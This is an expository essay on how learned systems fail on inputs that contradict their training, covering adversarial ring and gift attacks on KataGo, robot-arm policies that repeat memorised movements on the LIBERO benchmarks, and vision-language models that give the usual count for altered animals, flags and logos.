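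A match in July 2026 shows how large that head start is. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo. He received two stones and more time because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 valued the two stones at about 17 points and reported that KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours plus extra time (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points (강성전, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026).

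The best player in the world needed a two-stone advantage against KataGo in ordinary play, while a weaker player who knew about rings could give KataGo nine stones and still win. The comparison is rough because the two contests used different versions of KataGo and different conditions.

Other Go programs have the same flaw. The adversary, which had not trained against either program, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, also lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable to cyclic attacks.

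### The gift

Tseng and colleagues later found a different flaw. They took a version of the adversary from early in its training, before it had learned to exploit rings, and trained it against KataGo's network of December 2023. The new adversary won 91% of games against KataGo playing at 512 visits, eight times the number needed for superhuman play. The researchers call this method the *gift attack*, because KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones.

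A simplified version needs only three points in a row. KataGo plays White and, of these three points, has a stone only on the middle one. Black occupies all the other points next to the left and middle points, and White occupies all the other points next to the right one.

| Move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | empty | White | empty |
| White plays on the left | White | White | empty |
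| Black plays on the right and captures both stones | empty | empty | Black |
| White tries to recapture by playing in the middle | empty | White | empty |

The last row is the same as the first, so positional superko forbids White's recapture, at least until stones elsewhere on the board have changed. White has to play elsewhere first, and Black can then fill the middle point and secure the stones there. In the adversary's games, this saves a group that had been dead, which is disastrous for KataGo. White could have avoided this by first playing on the right to connect the stone to its neighbours.

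The recapture would be legal under situational superko, because it was White's turn in the first row and would be Black's turn after the last. So the same arrangement of stones can need to be judged differently under different rules.

Wu examined the network's raw outputs in these positions and found that its predictions did not vary with the superko rule, even though its inputs include which rules apply. Another input marks any move that superko forbids in the current position, but when KataGo offers the gift, the recapture is still two moves away and is not yet marked. The network would have to work out the problem from the arrangement of the stones and the rule.

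Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises. Similar shapes occur fairly often in real games, where a different order of moves makes the recapture legal and the gift harmless. The choice of superko rule affects the right move in far fewer than one position in a thousand, so, as with other rare exceptions, ignoring the rule adds almost nothing to the network's average training error.

If that guess is right, the gift is a clear case of an input that contradicts training, because the shape is familiar but the usual judgement of it is wrong. The contradiction is visible in the input, which includes both the rule and the recent moves. The mistake is also strange, since Tseng and colleagues note that the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without superko.

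### Adding the missing positions to training

An obvious remedy is *adversarial training*, which adds the inputs an attacker found to the training data. Wu began doing this in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions with a ring in progress. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring.

KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. By May 2023, that adversary won none of 50 games against a network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. It won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

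Tseng and colleagues found the same pattern in later networks. One defended network never lost to the original adversary, but after further training the adversary beat it in 92% of games. That training used 8% as much computing as the defence.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from two of the researchers' new adversaries, a ring adversary and a gift adversary, to the training data. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%. The researchers then trained another ring adversary, which needed the equivalent of 293 days of extra training on one V100 graphics processor. It made larger, more oblong rings and won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits.

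KataGo's network quickly learned to handle each kind of ring that Wu added. But what it learned did not extend to other rings, even though a person who can handle one kind can almost certainly handle them all.

The gift may be easier to remove because it depends on one small shape, but the evidence for that is weaker. The researchers built their next adversary from one that already used rings, so they did not test whether a new search would find another version of the gift.

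### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's additions made up a tiny part of the training data and came from only a few attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore used a much larger share of games against an adversary. They trained KataGo's 2022 network against the original adversary, trained the adversary to beat the new network, and repeated the cycle for nine rounds. While KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the latest adversary and the rest were against itself.

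In each round the network learned to beat its current adversary, winning over 95% of games at 256 visits, and kept its defences against earlier ones. But the adversary from the ninth round, which the network had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All the adversaries used rings, which differed mainly in their size, their position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a human player.

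The researchers also trained an adversary that had no access to the intermediate networks. It won 81% of games at 512 visits and used less than 5% as much computing as the defended network. Its method combines both kinds of failure. It leads KataGo to build part of its ring from "bamboo joints", two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. The pairs normally stay connected, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play at the other. At the end of the attack, the adversary threatens to split a joint and KataGo makes the usual connecting move. But that move fills a liberty that the ring needs, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next turn. KataGo should have captured one of the many vulnerable stones around the ring instead.

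The nine rounds of defensive training weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original undefended network won 66% of its games against the final defended one.

The experiment makes it unlikely that the problem was simply too few cyclic examples or too little variety among them, at least on this scale. Training on a larger set of attacks might still work. Finding the attacks took 5,114 processor-days, compared with 282 for the defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to generate attacks with less computation, or training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single one. They also suggest updating the program while it is in use, so that an attacker no longer has a fixed target.

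### Is the type of network to blame?

All the vulnerable programs that Wang and colleagues had identified probably used convolutional networks, though outsiders can't be certain about Golaxy and FineArt, which are closed-source. Each layer of such a network computes its values for a point mainly from nearby points, so information takes many layers to cross the board. Whether a ring closes depends on stones that are far apart, so it was reasonable to suspect that this design caused the vulnerability.

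Tseng and colleagues tested that hypothesis by training a vision transformer from scratch through self-play. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer. With 32,768 visits, the network played at about the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against one at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, again using rings. The flaw can therefore occur without a convolutional design, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. Including all its earlier training, the adversary had used more than four times as much computing as the transformer.

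That left self-play as the main cause the researchers suspected, but a newer experiment found that networks trained on human games can also be vulnerable. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The original adversary then played 720 games against each, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. It succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one.

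The convolutional network had not learned from self-play and still failed most of the time, so self-play can't be the only way the flaw arises. A simpler explanation is that rings are also rare in strong humans' games, though Ju and colleagues did not count them.

The mixed network's result is encouraging, but it was against an adversary trained to beat KataGo. Ju and colleagues did not run the harder test of training an adversary against the mixed network itself. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also did well against the original adversary, but it lost most of its games to one trained specifically against it.

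KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), listed experimental support for training them. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that the analysis service later adopted the first major release and now misreads complicated fights less often. It gives no results for cyclic positions, and the earlier experiment is a reason not to assume that the new design fixes the weakness there.

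### What more search can repair

Search can correct mistakes made by KataGo's network. More search nearly always helps, but how much it helps varies greatly between attacks. The table combines results from Wang and colleagues and from Tseng and colleagues, and all six adversaries in it use rings.

| Adversary | Its opponent | Wins with less search | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | KataGo, June 2022 | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million |
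| Retrained in 2023–24 | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| Larger rings | KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 |
| From the ninth round | network after nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 |
| Bamboo joints | network after nine rounds | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |
| Passes at the start | network after nine rounds | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 |

A search of ten million visits per move is not a practical defence. It takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, and the original adversary still won 36 of 50 games against it.

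The gift attack weakens much sooner as search increases. Wu attributes this to the network's blind spot covering only two or three moves. A search that tries the gift and then Black's capture reaches a position where the recapture is illegal. The program applies the rules of Go exactly, so it excludes the recapture whatever the network predicts. KataGo only needs enough visits for some of them to reach that position.

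A ring can be many moves from capture when KataGo makes its decisive mistake. A search that stops before the capture relies on the network's estimates of intermediate positions, and the network misjudges those positions too. More visits then mostly add wrong estimates to the average.

Distance cannot explain everything, because the last two adversaries in the table also use rings and almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits. This surprised Tseng and colleagues, who suspect that much depends on where an adversary's training starts and how it proceeds. They could not predict which attacks would still work against more search.

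Search also doesn't change the network during a game, so the program may have to solve the same problem again in another line of play. In October 2025 KataGo gained an experimental feature, off by default, that stores some of what the search finds. If a user explores a line and the search finds a good move that the network had missed, the program becomes far more likely to find that move from earlier positions. The feature helps only after the search has found the move once.

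### Does it matter if only an attacker finds these positions?

These failures could be seen as artificial. After KataGo appeared in 2019, many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it for analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses before their adversarial programs did. That is good evidence that ordinary games seldom reach such positions, so the weaknesses are unlikely to affect someone who uses KataGo to review a club game.

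The objection is weaker once an attack is public. Finding the ring attack took thousands of processor-days, but one expert was able to copy it from a set of game records. Other people have since used it against several programs, and a human expert has also reproduced attacks on the defended networks and the vision transformer. The adversary also won with legal moves, from positions that any opponent could in principle reach.

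An attacker also makes KataGo's average strength a less reliable guide to how well it will play. Against ordinary opponents the average is reliable, because the positions resemble those in KataGo's training games. The adversary, however, brings about a ring of stones in game after game. Under Ben-David and colleagues' bound, this makes the distance between training and use very large, so a low error rate in training no longer guarantees a low one in use.

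A lack of known failures is weak evidence that a program is reliable, even when nobody is attacking it, because people notice a mistake only if they know the right answer. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) gives an example from Awari, a much simpler board game than Go. Two top Awari programs, Marvin and Softwari, were thought to play almost perfectly until Romein and Bal compared their moves with a database of perfect play. The programs had chosen a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

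Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could never take over and, without hindsight, consistently do substantially better. A system can meet this standard without playing perfectly. None of the defended Go programs they tested met it. An amateur who took over while the ring was closing would capture the small group inside it and win.

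## Robot arms that repeat trained movements when the scene has changed

Moving a bottle to another part of the table is enough to expose gaps in what many learned robot arms can do, while exposing the gaps in KataGo's play took a specially trained opponent.

A *vision-language-action model* controls these arms. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs arm movements. Engineers usually start with a model that has already learned to relate images to text. They then train it to produce movements close to those in demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing the task correctly, usually under a person's control. This method is called *imitation learning*, and Pomerleau used it to teach ALVINN to steer.

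Three such models appear often in the research. OpenVLA produces movements one symbol at a time, as a language model produces words. π0 and its successor π0.5 start from random numbers and refine them, in about ten steps, into a short series of commands. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of π0.5 that produces ten commands at a time. Each command has seven numbers that specify how the gripper moves, how it rotates and whether it opens or closes. The arm carries out all ten commands before the model receives new images.

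### A test that repeats the training tasks

LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks, is the standard test for vision-language-action models. *LIBERO* (2023) originally introduced it for studying how robots keep learning new tasks over a lifetime. The usual version has four suites of ten tasks, with 50 fixed starting states per task, so a full test takes 2,000 runs.

Scores are close to the maximum. π0.5 succeeds in 96.9% of runs, and *HABILIS Brain 0* (Pahk, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,991 successes out of 2,000 for its own model.

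*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why such scores reveal little. A LIBERO test task has the same instruction, visual background, objects and rule for deciding whether the robot has succeeded as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts that a person can hardly see. A model can therefore score well by repeating the movement it learned for each scene, with small adjustments. In Ben-David and colleagues' bound, a LIBERO score measures the source error but gives almost no information about the other two terms.

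### Moving, replacing and removing the target

In one LIBERO task, the arm has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the can. When they removed the bottle, the gripper went to the usual spot and closed on nothing. When they kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm still reached for the salad dressing.

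They also moved the target by increasing distances. In the simulator, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero when the target was moved more than 0.2 units. π0.5, which had more varied training data, still sometimes succeeded at distances up to about 0.4 units. The gripper tended to head for the place where the object had been during training.

In another test, the arm could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

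Apart from the displacement curves, these are examples without success rates. Zhou and colleagues also ran a larger test, with 50 runs per task, in which they changed one aspect of the tasks at a time. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Leap-VLA*, reproduce the averages over the four suites:

| What changed | Does the trained movement still work? | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, texture or size of objects | mostly | 93.0% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
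| Wording of the instruction | yes | 97.3% | 90.5% | 95.8% |
| Background or lighting | yes | 68.0% | 38.8% | 52.8% |
| Positions of objects | no | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Goal of the task | no | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The high scores in the first two rows are less reassuring than they look because, as Gökmen and colleagues point out, a model that relies on familiar scenes would also do well there, since the movement it learned is still the right one. Rewording also wouldn't affect a model that ignored the instruction completely. Zhou and colleagues write in their introduction that the models are severely sensitive to rewording, but these averages don't support that. Their explanation in the results section, that the apparent stability comes from overfitting, is more convincing.

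### Which inputs are unfamiliar and which contradict training

Changes in wording, colour and lighting are covariate shift, because the correct movement stays the same. The background row shows that covariate shift alone can make the arm fail much more often.

A changed goal is the clearest example in the set of an input that contradicts training. The scene is familiar and the instruction is an ordinary sentence, but the right movement is no longer the one paired with that scene in training. The contradiction is visible in the input because the instruction states the new goal. It is also visible in the cases of the missing bottle and the soup can, where the camera image shows no salad dressing to pick up.

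The case with the nonsense instruction combines text unlike anything in training with an entirely familiar image. Even a crude check on the text would flag it, but the arm's behaviour followed the image.

A moved target is harder to classify. If no demonstration had a bottle in that spot, the input is out-of-distribution. But the bottle is familiar and the image shows where it is, so when the arm reaches for the old location, it also looks like a learned expectation overriding the evidence. The position test in the table swaps the objects' positions, so the new positions are not unfamiliar parts of the work surface. OpenVLA and π0 still failed every time on this test.

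If a scene appears in the demonstrations with only one instruction, a model can predict the movements from the scene alone, and its training loss will be no higher than if it had used the instruction.

### Why small errors grow

A robot's errors affect its later inputs because each command moves the arm and changes what its cameras record next, whereas a classifier's error on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph.

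Suppose a task takes T commands, and each command that differs from what the demonstrator would have done costs one unit. In states that the demonstrations cover, let the policy make an error with probability ε per command. The chance that its first error comes at command t is then at most ε. After that, the arm may be in a state that no demonstration contains. Training guarantees nothing there, so in the worst case every command from t to the end is wrong, at a cost of T − t + 1. Adding this up over all t gives

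expected cost ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound of this kind in 2010, with the simpler and slightly looser figure T²ε.

At 20 commands a second, an arm executes 1,000 commands in 50 seconds. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, the upper bound on the average number of wrong commands per run, T²ε, is 100. The sum above gives about 50, because about one run in ten contains an error, and in those runs the first error comes on average halfway through and makes the remaining 500 commands wrong. If errors had no effect on later inputs, the expected number of wrong commands would be Tε, or 0.1.

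Real arms usually do better than the worst case. If the gripper is a millimetre off course, the images look almost the same as they would on course, and the next command may bring it back. The bound matters more for long tasks, because doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the worst-case total error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers let the partly trained policy control the robot, often sharing control with an expert at first. The expert then labels each state the robot reached with the command that would have been right there. The engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole collection and repeat the cycle. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the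 formula for the shared control in round t:

πₜ = βₜπ* + (1 − βₜ)π̂ₜ

Here π* is the expert, π̂ₜ is the current policy and βₜ is the expert's share of control.

The training examples now come from the states that the policy reaches, including those that follow its own errors. If the trained policy has an error rate of ε on these states, the expected number of errors over T commands is Tε. In the example, that is 0.1 instead of 100.

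That improvement requires training to reach the same low ε on a wider and messier set of states. It also requires that the arm can recover from its errors, because the calculation only counts disagreements with the expert. If the arm's first error knocks a glass off the table, the task has failed even if the expert would agree with every later command.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and on playing Super Mario Bros., where it outperformed earlier methods. Its drawback is that an expert has to label many states.

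The arm in LIBERO-PRO heads for the empty spot from the start, so compounding errors can't be the main reason it reaches there. They do make recovery harder afterwards, because successful demonstrations are unlikely to include a gripper that has closed on nothing. DAgger would cover that situation only if the engineers sometimes moved or removed the bottle while collecting data.

### When an extra input makes a policy worse

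In imitation learning, giving a policy more information can make it perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) illustrates this with two driving policies. One receives a view of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard covered. The first policy learns to brake when the light is on, because the light and the braking almost always occur together in the recordings. On the road, the light comes on only once the car is already braking, so the first policy fails to brake when it should and drives worse than the second.

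The car's own speed can cause similar trouble. A car that waits 30 seconds at a red light, recorded at ten images a second, produces about 300 examples of a stationary car. The right action is to stay put in all but the last, so the rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is wrong only once in 300 examples, but a car that follows it never sets off. Researchers call this the inertia problem. In the related copycat problem, a policy that receives a history of observations learns to repeat its previous action.

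A test on recorded data won't reveal either fault. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* that such policies have low error on recordings but perform poorly once they are in control.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train a policy that can work with many different subsets of the inputs, then run it to find out which subset works. They validated this only in simplified settings. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) dealt with the case where the misleading input is known to be the previous action, which made it possible to train the policy without running it. Pfrommer and colleagues varied the system's starting state, which engineers can usually choose, to find inputs that only happen to correlate with the expert's actions. They tested this on two small control problems.

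*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that no special-purpose fix for one instance of the problem has been shown to work on another. It includes vision-language-action models that ignore their instructions as an instance, and cites the explanation that images supply so much data that a short instruction has little effect.

The same paper describes a dispute over whether causal confusion is a separate problem. Some researchers attribute it to covariate shift that the policy creates through its own actions. The two descriptions are compatible, because the policy relies on the wrong cue, and the cue stops working once the policy, rather than a person, produces it. The choice of description can still affect which remedy researchers choose, since those who blame the shift will collect labels in the states that the policy reaches, as DAgger does, instead of trying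 to remove the cue.

### A policy with no examples of stopping

There is also a simpler reason why the robot reaches for a missing bottle. Yang and colleagues point out that in every demonstration, the robot can do what the instruction asks and succeeds, so the model never learns when to keep still. When they gave their own model instructions that mentioned absent objects, it still manipulated whatever was there in essentially every run.

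They then made 240 training episodes to teach the arm to stay still when the instruction didn't fit the scene, without recording anything new. They paired existing scenes with instructions from other suites that mentioned at least one absent object, and set the correct movement to zero. This helped, but the arm still moved in about 41% of the video frames when the instruction didn't fit the scene.

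Yang and colleagues got much better results when they also trained the model to write a short description of the scene and a verdict on whether the instruction matched it. The arm then stayed still in all the mismatched runs, even when the verdict did not control the arm.

The first version of the verdict blocked every task in one suite's scenes, including the feasible ones. All the mismatched training examples came from those scenes and all the matching ones came from elsewhere, so the model learned to recognise the suite. After Yang and colleagues added matching instructions for the same scenes, the verdict blocked 166 of 180 mismatched runs and let through all 20 feasible ones. Twenty runs are too few to establish that it rarely blocks a feasible task, because a verdict that blocked 10% of them would still let all 20 through about one time in eight.

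### Results in late 2026

Models that succeed in nearly all standard runs of the LIBERO benchmark still fail most tests in which the trained movement is wrong. Pahk and colleagues' model succeeded in 99.55% of standard runs, but in only 18.05% of runs with changed positions and 21.45% of runs with changed goals.

Some newer methods do considerably better, but their scores are easy to misread:

| System | Changed positions | Changed goals | Average | Help with the changed tasks |
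|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, as Guo and colleagues report it | 20.8% | 1.3% | 11.0% | none |
| Guo and colleagues' model | 42.3% | 47.8% | 45.0% | none |
| Liu and colleagues' planner with a learned policy | 70.3% | 71.8% | 71.0% | practice from other starting states |
| π0.5, as Gökmen and colleagues report it | 26.6% | 26.0% | 26.3% | none |
| π0.5 with Gökmen and colleagues' steering | 45.6% | 52.1% | 48.9% | the target's true position |

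In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) first train a model to predict a video of the robot carrying out an instruction, then train a second part to produce the matching movements. For the LIBERO-PRO test, every model they compared had trained on the four standard LIBERO suites but not on the changed tasks. Their own model had also previously learned from a large collection of manipulation videos. The comparison with π0.5 is therefore a fair test of complete systems, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting video.

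Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRoboRL*, placed a planner, a language model that also takes in images, above a learned policy. The planner gives the policy one short command at a time, checks the result and chooses what to do next. This suits two-step instructions, such as moving the bowl and then turning on the stove, because the planner can split them into tasks that the policy has already learned.

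Liu and colleagues' 71% isn't comparable with Guo and colleagues' 45%. Liu's team trained the planner on the same changed tasks used in the test, though from different starting states, and began with a stronger policy, which scored 50.0% without a planner. The trained planner therefore added 21 points. Before training, the same planner reduced the score to 18.1%, so using a language model to direct a policy can make it perform much worse.

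Larger planners needed less training. One with 27 billion parameters, three times the size of the trained planner, scored 57.9% with no training. Claude Opus 4.7, using stored notes from earlier attempts at each task, had the highest score in the comparison, 82.4%.

A planner cannot supply a movement that the policy lacks. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system in which the planner handles rephrased instructions before they reach the policy, the part that moves the arm. The policy still has trouble when objects are in places that its training did not cover.

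Even a single model's scores vary between papers. On changed goals, π0.5 scores 1.3% in Guo and colleagues' table and 26.0% in Gökmen and colleagues'. Small differences in test setup can evidently change scores by more than most of the improvements that the papers report, so it's safest to compare systems only within one paper. For instance, *PREM* (Huang, Zhang and Xie, 2026) raised π0.5's score on changed positions from 25.7% to 43.1% by giving it a visual memory, and that gain is more informative than the final score.

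The same models do much better on inputs that are merely unfamiliar. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies the camera angle, the robot's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of objects. OpenVLA succeeded in only 15.6% of these tests. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported 87.8% for its own model and 85.7% for π0.5, which gets about 11% when the positions or the goal change in LIBERO-PRO. The two benchmarks don't perfectly separate unfamiliar inputs from those that contradict training, because a new starting pose also calls for a different movement. *ΔWAM* lists changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects as unsolved.

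### Does the benchmark invite memorisation?

LIBERO strongly encourages models to memorise. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,693 demonstrations for the 40 tasks, or about 42 per task, and the demonstrations of a task differ only slightly in layout. A model can therefore do well in training by learning a fixed movement for each scene. On this view, the fine-tuning explains a score of zero after someone moves the bottle, and a robot with broader experience would behave differently. Zhou and colleagues partly agree, since their main criticism is of the benchmark.

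Good evidence supports this view. π0.5 tolerated larger displacements than π0, and Guo and colleagues' model, which was trained on a wide range of videos, did far better than π0.5 after fine-tuning on the same suites.

But the failure also occurs outside LIBERO. In November 2026, Gökmen and colleagues reported that generalist policies often keep reaching for objects, or placing them at locations, from familiar training scenes. On a real arm, they tested a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a large set of recordings of real robots in many places. It often took the nearest object or the wrong one, and in six attempts it never picked up the furthest of several cups. Over 47 trials on ten tasks, it scored 32%, with partial successes counted as half.

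The arm could usually make the right movement. Without changing the model's weights, Gökmen and colleagues nudged its commands at each refinement step towards a target that a person or another model had pointed out. Across 45 trials, the score rose to 79%. In one simulated scene, the model took the wrong object from all 32 random starting points without steering. With steering, it picked up the butter it had been told to fetch from 26 of them.

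There were few trials, and the researcher who scored them knew which method was in use. The unaided score of 32% also reflects other kinds of failure, such as knocking cups over. In simulation, steering lowered π0.5's success with reworded instructions from 96.4% to 84.1%, because it sometimes interfered with movements that were already right.

Given the real-arm results, a shortage of scenes is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The kind of variation between scenes also matters. In the LIBERO-Plus results that Yang and colleagues reproduce, one team trained a later version of OpenVLA on LIBERO-Plus's own variations. The model's success rate with new camera angles rose from 56.4% to 92.8%, but its success rate with new starting poses fell slightly, from 31.9% to 30.3%.

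Gökmen and colleagues built a small artificial example that makes the missing variation easy to see. A policy received the positions of two objects and an instruction naming one of them, but every demonstration ended at the nearer object. Over many scenes, the policy learned to reach all parts of the workspace, but it hardly ever moved towards the farther object when the instruction named it. Even with the best of 1,024 sampled movements counted for each test, only 3% of tests succeeded. More scenes of the same kind would not have helped, because none would have shown that the instruction mattered.

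## Image models that count four legs on a five-legged animal

Questions about photographs are a cleaner test than robot tasks of how models handle images that contradict their training, because a model's answer doesn't change what it sees next. Researchers can show a model a picture of a five-legged dog, then the same picture with four legs, and compare its answers.

*Vision-language models*, which answer questions about images, do badly on such tests. Most of their wrong answers are the correct count for an ordinary animal, flag or logo. KataGo's network probably makes a similar mistake with the gift, judging a familiar shape by its usual outcome.

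### From pixels to an answer

A typical vision-language model joins two networks, a *vision encoder* and a language model. The encoder divides the image into a grid of small squares and computes a list of numbers for each square, which describes that square and reflects the squares around it. A small connecting network then converts each list into an *image token*, a list of the length the language model accepts. In LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, the encoder's lists have 1,152 numbers and the language model's have 896.

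The software also splits the question into words and pieces of words, and converts each into a list of the same length. The language model receives the image and text tokens as one sequence. In each layer, the model updates every position with information from earlier positions, using *attention* weights to set how much comes from each. At the last position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. If "4" is the most probable, the answer is usually "4".

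*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to answer a question about how many legs an animal has: find the legs and count them, or recognise the animal and recall how many it normally has. Both ways give the same answer in ordinary photographs, so training does little to favour counting. Recall is then a shortcut, like ALVINN's use of roadside grass to steer.

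### Extra legs, stripes and rows

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested five leading models of the time on altered pictures of familiar things: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures, but their mean accuracy on the altered ones was 17.05%. About three quarters of their answers about the altered pictures would have been correct for the normal versions.

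| Subject | What changed | Right count | Usual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | one extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Game boards | one row or column more or fewer | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Car and shoe logos | stripes, circles or other elements | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | one star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Invented grids of dots or tally marks | one cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |
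| Chess and xiangqi pieces | one piece missing or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |

The 17% average overstates how well the models count because it includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, half of them unaltered. The models scored 51% on those questions, about what guessing would give. They averaged 11.4% on the six counting tasks in the table.

The invented grids show that a model's expectation doesn't have to come from training data about the subject. No model could have memorised these patterns, but more than half of the wrong answers fit the pattern of the surrounding cells.

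Asking in other ways did not help much. When asked whether a five-legged animal had four legs, or an equivalent question about the other subjects, the models were right for only 25% of the altered pictures. Vo and colleagues also put each altered animal next to the original and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The right answer was always no, and the models gave it for 12% of the pairs.

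People can do the same task quickly. In a test with 78 participants, those who saw each picture for two seconds counted correctly for about 94% of the altered animals. Those who saw it for a fifth of a second counted correctly for about 50% and gave the usual count for 34%, so people also fall back on expectation when they barely see the picture.

Some of the tasks are poor evidence that models answer from expectation, though. A Go board with an extra line has 20 thin lines in one direction, and a model that answers 19 may simply be bad at counting that many.

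### Pairs of images that differ in one part

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, first posted in May 2026 and since revised) keeps most of the counts small to reduce this problem. The test has 554 pairs of images. For each pair, an image generator made an ordinary picture, such as a parrot with two legs, and then edited one kind of part, for instance giving the parrot four legs. The background, lighting and viewpoint stayed the same. The researchers checked every pair by hand and regenerated those that failed. The subjects include mammals, insects, cars, flags and currency symbols.

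Each question offered four counts: the true one, the usual one and two others. The researchers tested 16 models, 14 of them with freely available weights.

Mean accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human figures are majority votes of 25 people who had passed a screening test, so a typical individual would do somewhat worse. Still, the human scores show that the altered images are clear.

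A model's accuracy on ordinary images is a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B, an open model that is much smaller by most guesses, reached 64.6% on the altered images.

### Expectation or poor counting?

On the altered images, 39.1% of the models' answers were the usual count and 11.4% were some other wrong number. The usual count therefore made up 77% of the errors.

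Poor counting alone would spread the errors more evenly. A model that guessed among the three wrong options would choose the usual count a third of the time. A model that tended to miscount by one would choose it in about half of its errors, which is still too few to explain the results. For example, if the true count is three, the usual count is two and the options are one to four, a miscount by one is as likely to give four as two. The pattern also doesn't depend on the options, because the usual count made up about 74% of the errors when the models had to supply a number themselves.

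This is good evidence that the wrong answers come from a learned expectation. It is weaker evidence that the models could have counted correctly, since a model that can't count may also give the number it learned in training. Counting ability clearly plays some part, because accuracy on altered images fell from 69% with two parts to count to 20% with seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall this way, because recalling that a spider has eight legs is no harder than recalling that a bird has two.

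Accuracy on altered images also varied with what they showed. For insects and other crawling creatures, accuracy was 20%, and 73% of the answers were the usual count. For houses and other buildings, accuracy was 82%, and only 9% of the answers were the usual count. Insects nearly always have six legs, while houses in photographs have different numbers of chimneys, so training favors a particular count less strongly for houses. But insects' legs are also thin and numerous, which makes them harder to count, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the difficulty of counting.

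### Missing parts and added parts

Models gave the usual count 64–67% of the time when the edit had removed a part, such as a fourth leg, and 22–36% of the time when it had added parts, such as two extra tails.

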